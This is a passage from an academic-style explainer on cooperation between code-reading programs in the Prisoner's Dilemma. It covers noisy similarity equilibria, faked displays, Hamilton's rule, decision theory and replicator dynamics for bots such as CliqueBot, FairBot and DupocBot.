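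More generally, a player who lowers her threshold by a small amount Δ below the shared one reduces her own chance of cooperating by 2Δ, because her threshold falls and the measured difference rises. Her opponent's chance falls by Δ. She gains 2Δ from cooperating less but loses 3Δ because her opponent cooperates less, so she ends up worse off. Raising her threshold also leaves her worse off. Her own chance of cooperating stays the same, since the threshold and the difference rise together, but her opponent cooperates less.

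Two programs are therefore in equilibrium if they share any threshold above 0 and up to 1. They are also in equilibrium if both thresholds are 0 or lower, in which case both always defect. The cooperative equilibria exist only if cooperating gives the other player at least twice what the cooperator gives up. With the standard payoffs, it gives three times as much.

Noise makes these equilibria possible. Without it, a player facing a threshold of 0.75 could choose 0.25. The difference would be 0.5, so her program would defect while her opponent's cooperated, and she would earn 3. With noise, the same choice earns her 0.75, because her opponent cooperates only a quarter of the time. Noise makes the opponent's cooperation fall gradually as the difference grows, so even a small departure makes the opponent less likely to cooperate. Without noise, cooperation is an equilibrium only if both thresholds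 are exactly 0, and each program then cooperates only with an exact match, as CliqueBot does.

In this model, the equilibrium thresholds rise in proportion to the amount of noise, and the payoffs stay the same. But if the noise has no upper limit, as with a bell curve, full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, because two identical programs will sometimes appear too different to cooperate.

Selection can leave a population at one of the less cooperative equilibria, because each shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is evolutionarily stable against rare mutants with other thresholds. In a population that shares a threshold of 0.1, for example, everyone earns only 0.2. A mutant with a threshold of 0.75 cooperates with the others 10% of the time, but they never cooperate with it, so it earns −0.1.

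The possible outcomes also depend on how the difference between the programs is measured. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that a suitable measure can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoff, even if the measure takes only two values. But some of these measures are contrived, and may count two different programs as more alike than two copies of the same program. The range of outcomes narrows if the measure treats the players symmetrically, tends to be lowest for copies, and always lets a player appear as different as possible. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. This excludes deals in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time.

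The same work tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. In each run, two networks took turns training to maximize their own payoffs against each other. In 26 runs that began with random networks, the average payoff was −5.26, so the networks had essentially learned to defect.

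In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate when the measured difference was low and defect when it was high. The two networks then trained against each other. They lost some of the cooperation they had learned, but 26 of the runs still ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77.

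Random networks rarely learn to cooperate because defection is the best response to an opponent that ignores similarity. Cooperating conditionally helps a network only once its opponent does the same. The first CliqueBot in a population of DefectBots has the same problem.

### When the code shown is not the code that runs

So far, each program's information has come from the program its opponent actually runs. Suppose instead that a player can display one program and run another. Whatever program she displays, she can take any action without changing what her opponent sees, so she has undetectable deviations. If both players can do this, mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however sophisticated the displayed programs are.

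Checks that sometimes expose a false display can make cooperation possible again. Suppose everyone runs CliqueBot, and a check exposes a false display with probability v. A player who displays CliqueBot but runs DefectBot gets 3 if the check misses this and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 3(1 − v). An honest player gets 2, so deception gives no advantage if v is at least one third. Cryptography is one way to make a commitment credible, although *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that it brings new security and integrity risks.

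People can be partly transparent to each other without any code. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) gives the example of two companies that might learn of each other's plans through leaks. If each company expects a planned defection to leak, cooperating may be rational for both. The paper adds that two countries might benefit from spying on each other.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, work out when this is enough for cooperation. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switches to defection, the other will notice with probability d and defect too. Switching would then lower the other's chance of cooperating from β to (1 − d)β, a drop of dβ. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, she should cooperate when

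dβb ≥ c.

With the standard payoffs, dβ must be at least one third. This matches the evidential reasoner's earlier rule that u − v must exceed one third, except that here equality is enough. A player who expects cooperation 60% of the time needs to believe the other would notice at least 56% of the time. If she expects cooperation less than a third of the time, even certain detection isn't enough.

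Capraro and Halpern use the rule to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, where nobody can detect a change of mind. They argue that people bring in beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice. Such beliefs can explain a choice even when they are wrong, but selection acts on what players actually earn. If nobody could detect a change of mind, defectors would spread through a population that cooperated out of fear of detection.

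Players can fake similarity too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* considers players who always try to make the measured difference read 0 and fail with probability p. If both use a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. A player who switches to always defecting earns 3(1 − p), because her opponent cooperates whenever the faking works. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if faking fails at least a third of the time. At a shared threshold of 0.5, faking must fail at least half the time, because players who cooperate less have less to lose by defecting.

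Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, study a population in which individuals differ in preferences and sophistication. Sophistication lowers an individual's payoff but gives her some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about what she will do. When deception fails, the players know each other's preferences.

Heller and Mohlin show that in almost all games, even when deception is easy and its cost is low, a population can be stable only if every match produces the highest possible total payoff. This result does not guarantee that a stable population exists. In games where players can punish each other, as they can by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome with the highest total payoff is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To define this effective cost, they divide the cost of each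 level of extra sophistication by the chance that it deceives the least sophisticated opponents, and take the lowest result.

With the standard payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1. Suppose one extra level of sophistication is available and deceives simple opponents half the time. Mutual cooperation is then stable if using that level reduces a player's payoff by more than 0.5. If the reduction is smaller, sophisticated deceivers can invade a population of cooperators. Mutual defection isn't stable either, since mutants that defect against everyone else but cooperate with each other can invade it.

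## Programs with a shared origin

A program can face a predictable opponent without learning anything about it. Programs in an evolving population are copies of earlier programs. If copies of the same ancestor tend to stay near each other, cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. CooperateBot dies out under random matching, but it can take over a population if this tendency is strong enough.

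### When like meets like

Take a population that contains only CooperateBot and DefectBot. Write Pr(C | C) for the chance that a cooperator's opponent cooperates, and Pr(C | D) for the chance that a defector's opponent cooperates. Under random matching both equal p, the share of cooperators. In general, the standard payoffs give

cooperator: 3 Pr(C | C) − 1
defector: 3 Pr(C | D).

Cooperators earn more when Pr(C | C) − Pr(C | D) is greater than 1/3. This difference is the assortment, r, and the replicator equation becomes

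dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3r − 1).

When r is 0, this is the equation from the opening section, and the cooperators' share always falls. If r stays above 1/3, their share rises from any starting value. At exactly 1/3, the two types earn the same, and only drift changes their shares.

The two probabilities constrain each other, because every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector. This means that p × Pr(D | C) must equal (1 − p) × Pr(C | D), which gives

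Pr(C | C) = p + r(1 − p) and Pr(C | D) = p(1 − r).

A simple process with these probabilities pairs each program with its own type with probability r and otherwise with a random member of the population. Suppose r is 0.5 and 1% of programs cooperate. A cooperator then meets another cooperator 50.5% of the time and earns 0.515 on average, while a defector meets a cooperator 0.5% of the time and earns 0.015. If r stays at 0.5, cooperators make up half the population after 9.2 units of time. But the first cooperator has no copy to meet, so it earns −1 and must still leave offspring for cooperation to spread.

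### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the general condition in 1964. If an act costs the actor c and gives its partner b, the act spreads when

rb > c.

With the standard payoffs, c is 1 and b is 3, so r must exceed 1/3. Early work often calculated r from family trees. *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) instead uses the difference between the two conditional probabilities, which applies whatever causes the correlation. With this definition, r can be negative if individuals tend to avoid others like themselves.

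Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show how the two definitions fit together. Suppose each child copies its type from one of its two parents at random. When cooperators are rare, a cooperating child almost always has one cooperating parent, so its sibling cooperates half the time. A defecting child's sibling almost never cooperates. The value of r is therefore 1/2, and it stays the same as cooperators become common. For half-siblings, r is 1/4. With the standard payoffs, cooperation therefore spreads among full siblings but not among half-siblings.

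A program usually has one parent, so its offspring are identical unless a copying error occurs. The value of r then depends on how often siblings meet. If they play each other 40% of the time and otherwise meet opponents at random, r is 0.4.

As described earlier, an evidential reasoner cooperates when u − v exceeds 1/3, where u is the chance that the opponent cooperates given that the reasoner cooperates, and v is the chance that the opponent cooperates given that the reasoner defects. If the reasoner knows the population's meeting frequencies but cannot see its opponent, it sets u to Pr(C | C) and v to Pr(C | D), so it cooperates in exactly the populations where cooperators spread. A causal reasoner who cares only about its own payoff treats the opponent's act as fixed and defects at every value of r.

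### Fitness as evidential expected utility

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that this agreement follows from the form of the calculation. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice weights each outcome by the probability of the circumstances that produce it. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the classic statement of evidential decision theory, weights it by the probability of those circumstances given the act. The average payoff of a type A in a population has the same two forms:

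random matching: Σ Pr(B) × π(A, B)
correlated matching: Σ Pr(B | A) × π(A, B),

where the sum runs over every type B that A might meet. Random matching is a special case of the second formula, in which the type of the program makes no difference to whom it meets.

Skyrms's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people, Max and Moritz. Mutual cooperation pays 0.9 each and mutual defection 0.6 each, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Max thinks that Moritz will make the same choice as he does with probability 0.9. On Jeffrey's formula, his choices are worth:

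cooperate: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81
defect: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64.

If Max instead treats Moritz's choice as independent of his own, with even odds, cooperating is worth 0.45 and defecting 0.80.

Causal theorists object that the first calculation treats Max as able to affect Moritz's choice. That objection does not apply to the same calculation for a population. If 90% of cooperators' meetings are with cooperators and 90% of defectors' are with defectors, then cooperators earn 0.81 on average and defectors earn 0.64. The independent weights give the wrong averages. Skyrms does not conclude that Max should cooperate, since a formula for average offspring need not be a formula for rational choice.

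In the 1983 edition of his book, Jeffrey added a requirement to his theory that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best once the chooser has finally decided on it. After Max has decided to cooperate, carrying out the decision gives him no further information about Moritz, so defecting looks better and cooperation isn't ratifiable.

Skyrms defines a counterpart of Jeffrey's test for populations and uses it to extend evolutionary stability to correlated matching. A strategy is adaptively ratifiable if it earns more than the population average whenever nearly everyone uses it, given the meeting probabilities in that population. Under random matching, with one kind of mutant at a time, this is the ordinary definition of evolutionary stability. With the standard payoffs and a constant r above 1/3, cooperation is adaptively ratifiable because, even when nearly all programs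 cooperate, the few defectors meet each other more often than they would by chance. Cooperation still fails Jeffrey's test because Max's decision removes the correlation between his act and Moritz's.

The strongest result concerns perfect self-matching, in which every program meets only its own type. A strategy is strictly efficient if it earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against itself. Skyrms proves that such a strategy takes over whenever it is present at the start, even if another strategy strictly dominates it. Each type t always earns π(t, t), whatever the population's makeup, so if s is strictly efficient, the ratio of its share to t's grows at the constant rate π(s, s) − π(t, t). CooperateBot earns 2 against itself and DefectBot earns 0, so CooperateBots that start at 1% of the population reach half of it after 2.3 units of time.

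### Recognition and distance

So far r has been constant, but many of the processes that bring cooperators together work better when cooperators are common. In Skyrms's detection model, individuals first meet at random. Two cooperators who meet recognize each other and stay together. Everyone else goes back into a pool and gets a random partner from it.

If p is the share of cooperators, a fraction p of them find a partner in the first round. The pool then contains p(1 − p) cooperators and 1 − p defectors, so p/(1 + p) of it consists of cooperators. Counting both rounds,

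Pr(C | C) = 2p/(1 + p) and Pr(C | D) = p/(1 + p).

With Max and Moritz's payoffs, cooperators earn 1.8p/(1 + p) and defectors earn (0.6 + p)/(1 + p). These are equal when p is 0.75. Above 75% cooperators take over, and below it they die out:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The assortment r in this model is p/(1 + p). It is close to 0 when cooperators are rare, because they seldom meet each other in the first round. This kind of recognition can therefore protect cooperation once it is common but can't get it started. The standard payoffs lower the tipping point to 50%, where r reaches 1/3.

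Proximity can produce correlation without recognition, even when cooperators are rare. Suppose programs sit along a line, each plays the neighbor on either side, and offspring take the places next to their parent. A lone cooperator earns −1 per match. In a block of two or more cooperators surrounded by many defectors, only the programs at the two ends play a defector, once each, so a block of L cooperators averages 2 − 3/L per match. Two cooperators average 0.5 and ten average 1.7, while the defectors as a whole average close to 0.

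The opposite happens to a defector among cooperators. It earns 3 per match when alone, but once it has a copy next to it, each of the two averages only 1.5. The cooperators right beside them average 0.5, but cooperators as a whole average close to 2. If offspring scatter at random instead of staying nearby, r returns to 0 and defectors win again.

Alger and Weibull have a model in which the correlation comes from groups. A new type appears in one group of n members and spreads to an average of μ of them. Members choose a partner from their own group with probability g, and from the rest of a very large population otherwise. A program of the new type then meets another with probability

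g(μ − 1)/(n − 1),

which is also r, since almost no one else ever meets the new type. Their example is a class of 100 business students, 40 of whom adopt a new business ethic, where half of all partnerships are between classmates. This gives r of about 0.2, too low for cooperation at the standard payoffs. At least 68 of the 100 would have to adopt it.

If people can see which class a potential partner comes from, r must be calculated separately for each kind of pair. It is 0 between classes and 39/99, or about 0.39, within the class. The same 40 students can now do well by cooperating with classmates and defecting against everyone else.

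### What has to be shared

Selection depends on how similar programs are in the part that decides whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose all programs in a population descend from a recent ancestor and share 9,999 of their 10,000 lines. The last line is "return C" in half of them and "return D" in the other half. If they meet at random, r is 0 and the cooperators die out, even though any two programs are at least 99.99% identical. Defectors benefit from the shared lines as much as cooperators do.

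Conversely, programs with nothing else in common can sustain cooperation if those with the same last line tend to meet. Hamilton wrote in 1975, in a passage quoted in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms 2002), that altruists might settle together because they are relatives, because they recognize each other, or because a single gene affects both their altruism and their choice of habitat, and that it makes no difference which. But the matching has to follow the last line itself, which makes the decision. If it follows a separate marker, a mutant can keep the marker and defect. Biologists know this weakness from green beards, their term for visible markers by which altruists recognize each other.

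Copies of a program are also connected in a way that does not depend on who meets whom. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the main example in the essay *Can you control the past?*, the two copies must act the same way. This logical correlation holds within a single match. Lineage correlation, which r measures here, is how much more often programs with the same act meet across the whole population. A logical reasoner takes only logical correlation into account.

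Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. Suppose that 1% of a randomly matched population consists of copies of one logical reasoner. Any two copies are perfectly correlated logically, but a copy that cannot see its opponent has only a 1% chance of facing another. It should defect, because cooperating is better only when the chance of facing its own procedure exceeds 1/3. In a population of CooperateBots and DefectBots with r at 0.5, cooperation spreads even though no program deliberates.

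Suppose a single reasoner is placed at random in that second population and told only how often the existing types meet. If an evidential reasoner applies those frequencies to itself, it cooperates. But its choice and its place in the population are independent, so cooperating leaves it 1 worse off than defecting. The causal and logical reasoners both defect and avoid this loss. The evidential reasoner has used frequencies from one group of programs to predict the opponents of a program outside that group, much as it did in the smoking problem.

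The comparison changes once each kind of reasoner has descendants that play each other half the time. Let q be the share of cooperators in the rest of the population. Copies of the evidential reasoner now average

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (3q − 1) = 0.5 + 1.5q,

while copies of the causal reasoner average 1.5q. The logical reasoner also cooperates, because it has a 50% chance of facing its own function, and it earns as much as the evidential one. Selection therefore favors both over the causal reasoner by the same margin. It cannot separate them here, even though they cooperate for different reasons.

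### The causal reading of Hamilton's rule

Hamilton preferred to count what he called inclusive fitness. This starts with an individual's own payoff, subtracts whatever other individuals' behavior contributed, and adds the effects of the individual's behavior on others, each multiplied by r. With the standard payoffs, cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so cooperating is worth 3r − 1 and defecting is worth 0, whatever the partner does.

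Okasha and Martens use a simpler version, in which a player's utility is its own payoff plus r times its partner's:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 2r | 3r − 1 |
| Defect | 3 − r | 0 |

Cooperating is better than defecting by 3r − 1 in both columns. A reasoner with this utility will therefore cooperate when r is greater than 1/3, even if it holds the partner's act fixed, as causal decision theory requires. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual cooperation when r is above 1/3 and mutual defection when r is below 1/3.

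In *Hamilton meets causal decision theory*, Martens (2019) uses this parallel to argue that the two ways of counting are not interchangeable. One is inclusive fitness, and the other adds up what each type itself receives, as in Skyrms's correlated formula. Martens accepts that the two are mathematically equivalent but finds the causal meaning of the second ambiguous. He argues that only inclusive fitness properly separates the causes of altruism's spread. The example above shows the appeal of this view. A cooperator's high average payoff comes from what its partners do, which its own act does not cause. Inclusive fitness instead counts what the cooperator loses by its act and whom the act helps.

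Skyrms (2002) explains why the totals agree. In his terms, Hamilton's correction is the difference between Jeffrey's expectation and Savage's. Averaged over all cooperators, the extra benefit they receive from each other equals the extra benefit they give each other, so it can be counted as either received or given.

This equivalence doesn't help the causal reasoner described in earlier sections, which cared only about its own payoff. The causal reading includes the correlation in what the reasoner values, rather than in the probabilities as the evidential reading does. To cooperate at r = 0.5, the causal reasoner would therefore have to value its partner's payoff half as much as its own, and a programmer who builds that in has submitted a different program.

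Hamilton's argument for the equivalence also depends on two assumptions, which Birch identifies in *Hamilton’s Two Conceptions of Social Fitness*. The first, weak additivity, limits how far the effect of one individual's act may depend on what others do. The second, actor's control, requires the actor's own genes to control the act. When weak additivity fails, neither way of counting works in its original form. When actor's control fails, counting what each type receives may still work, but inclusive fitness does not. Actor's control is doubtful for programs that read code, because whether CliqueBot helps its partner depends on the partner's code as well as its own.

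### Partly Kantian preferences

Alger and Weibull let selection act on preferences instead of acts. Individuals know how their population is matched but not what their partner wants. Each chooses the act that best satisfies its own preferences, and the resulting payoffs determine how its type fares. They find that selection favors people who maximize

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where x is their own strategy, y is their partner's, and κ is a number from 0 to 1. The first term is the player's payoff. The second is what the player would get if the partner also chose x, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow. They call κ the degree of morality, and the value that selection favors is r, measured when mutants are rare.

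The proof relies on what a rare mutant earns. Suppose that all residents play x and a few mutants play y. A mutant meets another mutant with probability r and otherwise meets a resident, so it averages

(1 − r) π(y, x) + r π(y, y).

This is also the utility that a resident with κ = r would get from y. Such residents play the strategy that maximizes this utility, so if that strategy is unique, a mutant that plays anything else earns less. If residents behave differently from people with κ = r, some mutant can invade, again under a uniqueness condition. Mutants can therefore invade a population of purely selfish people in many games whenever r is positive.

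With the standard payoffs, a player with degree of morality κ cooperates when κ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule. Alger and Weibull's own Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 5 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. In that game, players defect if κ is 1/4 or less, cooperate if it is 2/3 or more, and randomize in between. At κ = 1/2 they cooperate two thirds of the time. Selfishness survives if r is below 1/4, because selfish and slightly moral players both defect.

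The formula ranks strategies as an evidential reasoner would if it thought its partner would copy its strategy with probability κ and otherwise play y. Alger and Weibull's players instead hold their partner's strategy fixed, as causal reasoners do, but care about what would happen if others acted likewise. Since r depends on who meets whom, the model predicts that the same person will be quite moral within the family and close to selfish in a large market.

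### Where the readings differ

With the standard payoffs, evidential reasoning, concern for the partner and Kantian preferences all lead to cooperation above r = 1/3 and defection below it, so selection cannot show which is the right interpretation. That is because cooperating always costs 1 and always gives the partner 3. In Max and Moritz's game, cooperating costs 0.1 if the partner cooperates but 0.6 if the partner defects, and the readings make different predictions:

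| | Mutual cooperation is stable if | Mutual defection is stable if |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated selection on the two acts | r > 1/4 | r < 2/3 |
| Kantian preferences with κ = r | r > 1/4 | r < 2/3 |
| Own payoff plus r times the partner's | r > 1/9 | always |

The matching rates in Skyrms's example give r = 0.8. If a player adds 0.8 times its partner's payoff to its own, it gets 1.08 from defecting against a defector and 0.80 from cooperating, so mutual defection looks stable. But rare cooperators would earn 0.72 on average while defectors earn 0.60, so cooperators would take over. When r is 0.2, giving the partner's payoff a weight of 0.2 makes mutual cooperation look stable, but selection would eliminate it. When r is between 1/4 and 2/3, the outcome depends on the population's starting mix. At r = 0.5, cooperators take over only if they start above 60%.

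The causal reading can be repaired. Okasha and Martens note that Hamilton's rule holds exactly in such games if b and c are statistical averages measured in the population instead of entries in the payoff table. But these averages can change as cooperators become more common, so they do not give an individual fixed values to act on.

Skyrms's 2002 paper uses an extreme case to show how the simple version goes wrong. Two clones play a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Adding the partner's whole payoff to one's own gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 for either mixed outcome. These totals suggest that selection will produce a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Skyrms calls that wrong because clones only meet their own type, so cooperators always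 get 3 and defectors always get 2.

His criticism assumes that a program either always cooperates or always defects. If programs can also flip their own coins, one that cooperates two thirds of the time earns 3.33 on average against its copies. This is more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating, because when only one copy defects, the two earn 7 and 1, for a total of 8 instead of 6. A player with the modified payoffs is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at this same mixture, which is also the one Alger and Weibull's formula gives at κ = 1. Under perfect self-matching, a population of CooperateBots playing this game would shrink relative to a program that defects against its own copies a third of the time.

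## Running selection on a table of programs

Hamilton's rule deals with programs that treat every opponent alike. A program that reads code can cooperate with one opponent and defect against another, so selection depends on what each program earns against every other. The fitness table lists those payoffs, with one row per program.

The replicator equation works in continuous time. By hand it is easier to go one generation at a time, using the generational rule from the opening section with a base fitness F₀ added, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

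new share = old share × (F₀ + f) / (F₀ + f̄).

Here f is again the program's average payoff, f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, and F₀ is the fitness an individual has before it plays anyone. A larger F₀ slows selection because payoffs then have less effect on the number of offspring. The examples below use F₀ = 1, so a program that earns −1 in every match leaves no offspring.

Programs can also spread by imitation. Suppose each player compares her last payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and, if the other player earned more, switches to that player's program with a probability proportional to the difference. Schlag showed in 1998 that this behavior produces the replicator equation.

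### A clique among defectors

Let x be CliqueBot's share in a population that otherwise consists of DefectBots. CliqueBot earns 2x, DefectBot earns 0 and the average is 2x², so

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so CliqueBots grow from any positive share. As shown in the opening section, DefectBot is not evolutionarily stable. This is because CliqueBot weakly dominates it, meaning that CliqueBot never earns less and sometimes earns more, and no weakly dominated strategy is evolutionarily stable.

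The growth is very slow at first, because members of a rare clique seldom meet each other. CliqueBots need about 5 units of time to go from 10% of the population to half, 51 units from 1%, and 502 from 0.1%. The same equation applies to any program that defects against DefectBot and cooperates with its own copies, such as FairBot or DupocBot, but not to GroundedFairBot, which loses a little to every DefectBot it meets.

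Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, first circulated in 1989, describes a general version of this invasion. Suppose a game has several evolutionarily stable strategies and the population is using one with a low payoff. A mutant carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and looks for it in opponents. It plays a better strategy with other mutants and the population's strategy against everyone else, so it loses nothing against them. Robson called this a secret handshake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the handshake has the same weakness as a green beard. CliqueBot avoids this weakness because its signal is its entire code, including the line that chooses its move.

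### Rival cliques

Now suppose that two CliqueBots with different texts hold 60% and 40% of the population. They defect against each other, so they earn 1.2 and 0.8, and the average is 1.04. In the next generation the larger clique has

0.6 × 2.2 / 2.04 = 64.7%.

Its share then rises to 71%, 79%, 87%, 94%, 97% and 99%. If the two cliques had started with each other's shares, the other one would have won. In continuous time, the first clique's share x follows

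dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2x − 1),

which is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. At one half the cliques are in balance, but any small difference grows. (*Replicator Dynamics* includes this game, with the payoffs halved, among its exercises.)

Adding DefectBots or more cliques doesn't change which clique wins. If two cliques have shares x and y, the ratio x/y grows at the rate 2(x − y), regardless of the rest of the population. The clique largest at the start therefore stays largest and eventually takes over.

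A worse program can win this way. In the clique described earlier, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, so members average 1.6 against each other. Members of a clique of full cooperators earn 2, but the first clique still displaces them if it starts with more than 55.6% of the population, and everyone then earns 1.6.

Programs that cooperate despite differences in their code have an advantage here. Suppose one CliqueBot has 40% of the population and three differently formatted FairBots have 20% each. As Barasz and colleagues proved, the FairBots cooperate with each other, so each earns 1.2 while the CliqueBot earns 0.8. The FairBots take over the population and keep equal shares. If the three had instead been differently formatted CliqueBots, each would have earned 0.4, and the CliqueBot with 40% would have won.

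Initial proportions also affected the outcome in a repeated game considered by a commenter on *the darwin pregame*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The population consisted of one clique and two kinds of fair program that differed in how they responded to the clique.

### CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot

Cliques never give anything to outsiders. The path is more complicated when the population includes a program that defectors can exploit. Let c, d and f be the shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. Since they add up to 1, the payoffs are

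Let c, d and f be the population shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, with c + d + f = 1. CooperateBot's expected payoff is 2c − d + 2f = 2 − 3d, DefectBot's is 3c, and FairBot's is 2c + 2f = 2 − 2d. The average payoff across the population is 2 − 2d − 2df.

Start with 60% CooperateBots, 20% DefectBots and 20% FairBots. They earn 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6, and the average is 1.52. With base fitness added, DefectBot's share in the next generation is 0.2 × 2.8 / 2.52, or 22.2%. CooperateBot falls to 57.1% and FairBot rises to 20.6%. The table continues the calculation, with payoffs in parentheses and shares rounded:

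| Generation | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% (1.40) | 20% (1.80) | 20% (1.60) | 1.52 |
| 4 | 48% (1.14) | 29% (1.43) | 23% (1.42) | 1.29 |
| 8 | 36% (1.02) | 33% (1.08) | 31% (1.34) | 1.14 |
| 12 | 31% (1.29) | 24% (0.92) | 46% (1.52) | 1.31 |
| 16 | 31% (1.74) | 9% (0.92) | 61% (1.83) | 1.72 |
| 20 | 31% (1.94) | 2% (0.94) | 67% (1.96) | 1.94 |

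DefectBots spread at first by exploiting CooperateBots, but this leaves fewer CooperateBots to exploit. DefectBot earns more than FairBot only when c > 2f, meaning there are more than two CooperateBots for each FairBot. FairBot always earns d more than CooperateBot, so the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots keeps falling as long as any DefectBots remain. Once it drops below 2, DefectBots decline relative to FairBots from then on.

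FairBot's payoff is above the average by exactly 2df, so

df/dt = 2df²,

where the left side is the rate of change of FairBot's share and the d on the right is DefectBot's share. FairBot's share therefore never falls. If the population starts with 98% CooperateBots and 1% of each of the others, DefectBots first take over almost everything. But the FairBots still have their 1%, and from there they grow about as slowly as CliqueBots do among DefectBots.

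CooperateBot survives in the example, with a final share of about 32%. It never earns more than FairBot and sometimes earns less, so FairBot weakly dominates it. The replicator equation eliminates every strictly dominated strategy if all strategies are present at the start, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it need not eliminate weakly dominated ones. CooperateBot earns less than FairBot only against DefectBots, so the two earn the same once DefectBots are gone. CooperateBot's final share depends on the starting mix but cannot be above two thirds, because above that DefectBots would earn more than 2 and spread again.

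### Eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues ran selection with the eight programs from their transparency experiments, this time letting each program read its opponent's code in full. The table below applies the standard payoffs to the outcomes they proved. The last column shows each program's payoff when all eight have equal shares.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | Equal shares |
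|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.00 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
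| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

When all programs start with equal shares of the population, only DupocBot, TitForTatBot and OBot earn more than the average payoff of 1.03. OBot gets most of its payoff by exploiting TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot. It earns nothing against DupocBot or copies of itself, so its early success does not last.

Before running selection, Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria, allowing players to randomize over programs. There are infinitely many, but mixing 21 "extreme" equilibria produces all the others. These 21 belong to three separate groups, which mathematicians call components:

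| Component | Extreme equilibria | Matches with mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0% | 0 |

They then drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mix of the eight programs equally likely. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955, only TitForTatBot in 30, only CooperateBot in 7, and alone in 8. Its final share ranged from 15% to 100%. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 0.4% of possible starting mixes could still end differently.

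The payoff table shows why DupocBot has to be in the final population. Let c and t be the final shares of CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, with DupocBot making up the rest. All three programs earn 2 in this mix, so neither DefectBot nor OBot can earn more than 2 against it. DefectBot would earn 3c, so c is at most 2/3. OBot would earn 2c + 3t, so that sum is at most 2. Together, these limits mean DupocBot makes up at least one ninth of the population.

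DupocBot also prevents populations from settling in the other two components. The partially cooperative equilibrium consists of one half CooperateBot, one third OBot and one sixth EBot. A rare DupocBot earns 1.5 against this mix, the same as its members. But DupocBots earn 2 from each other, while the mix averages 0.83 against them, so they can invade. The fully defecting equilibria consist of DefectBots and sometimes OBots. DupocBot earns 0 against both and 2 against its copies, so it can invade in the same way as CliqueBot.

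Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other lists of programs, and also assuming the other possible answer to the open question about proof length. On that assumption, DupocBot finds proofs that DBot and EBot will cooperate, so it cooperates with them and gets 2 from each instead of 3.

| Programs | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven: the original list without CupodBot | 100% |
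| Eight: the original list | 100% |
| Eight, under the other answer about proof length | 95.9% |
| Ten: CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 97.5% |
| Twelve: CIMCIC and DIMDID also added | 100% |

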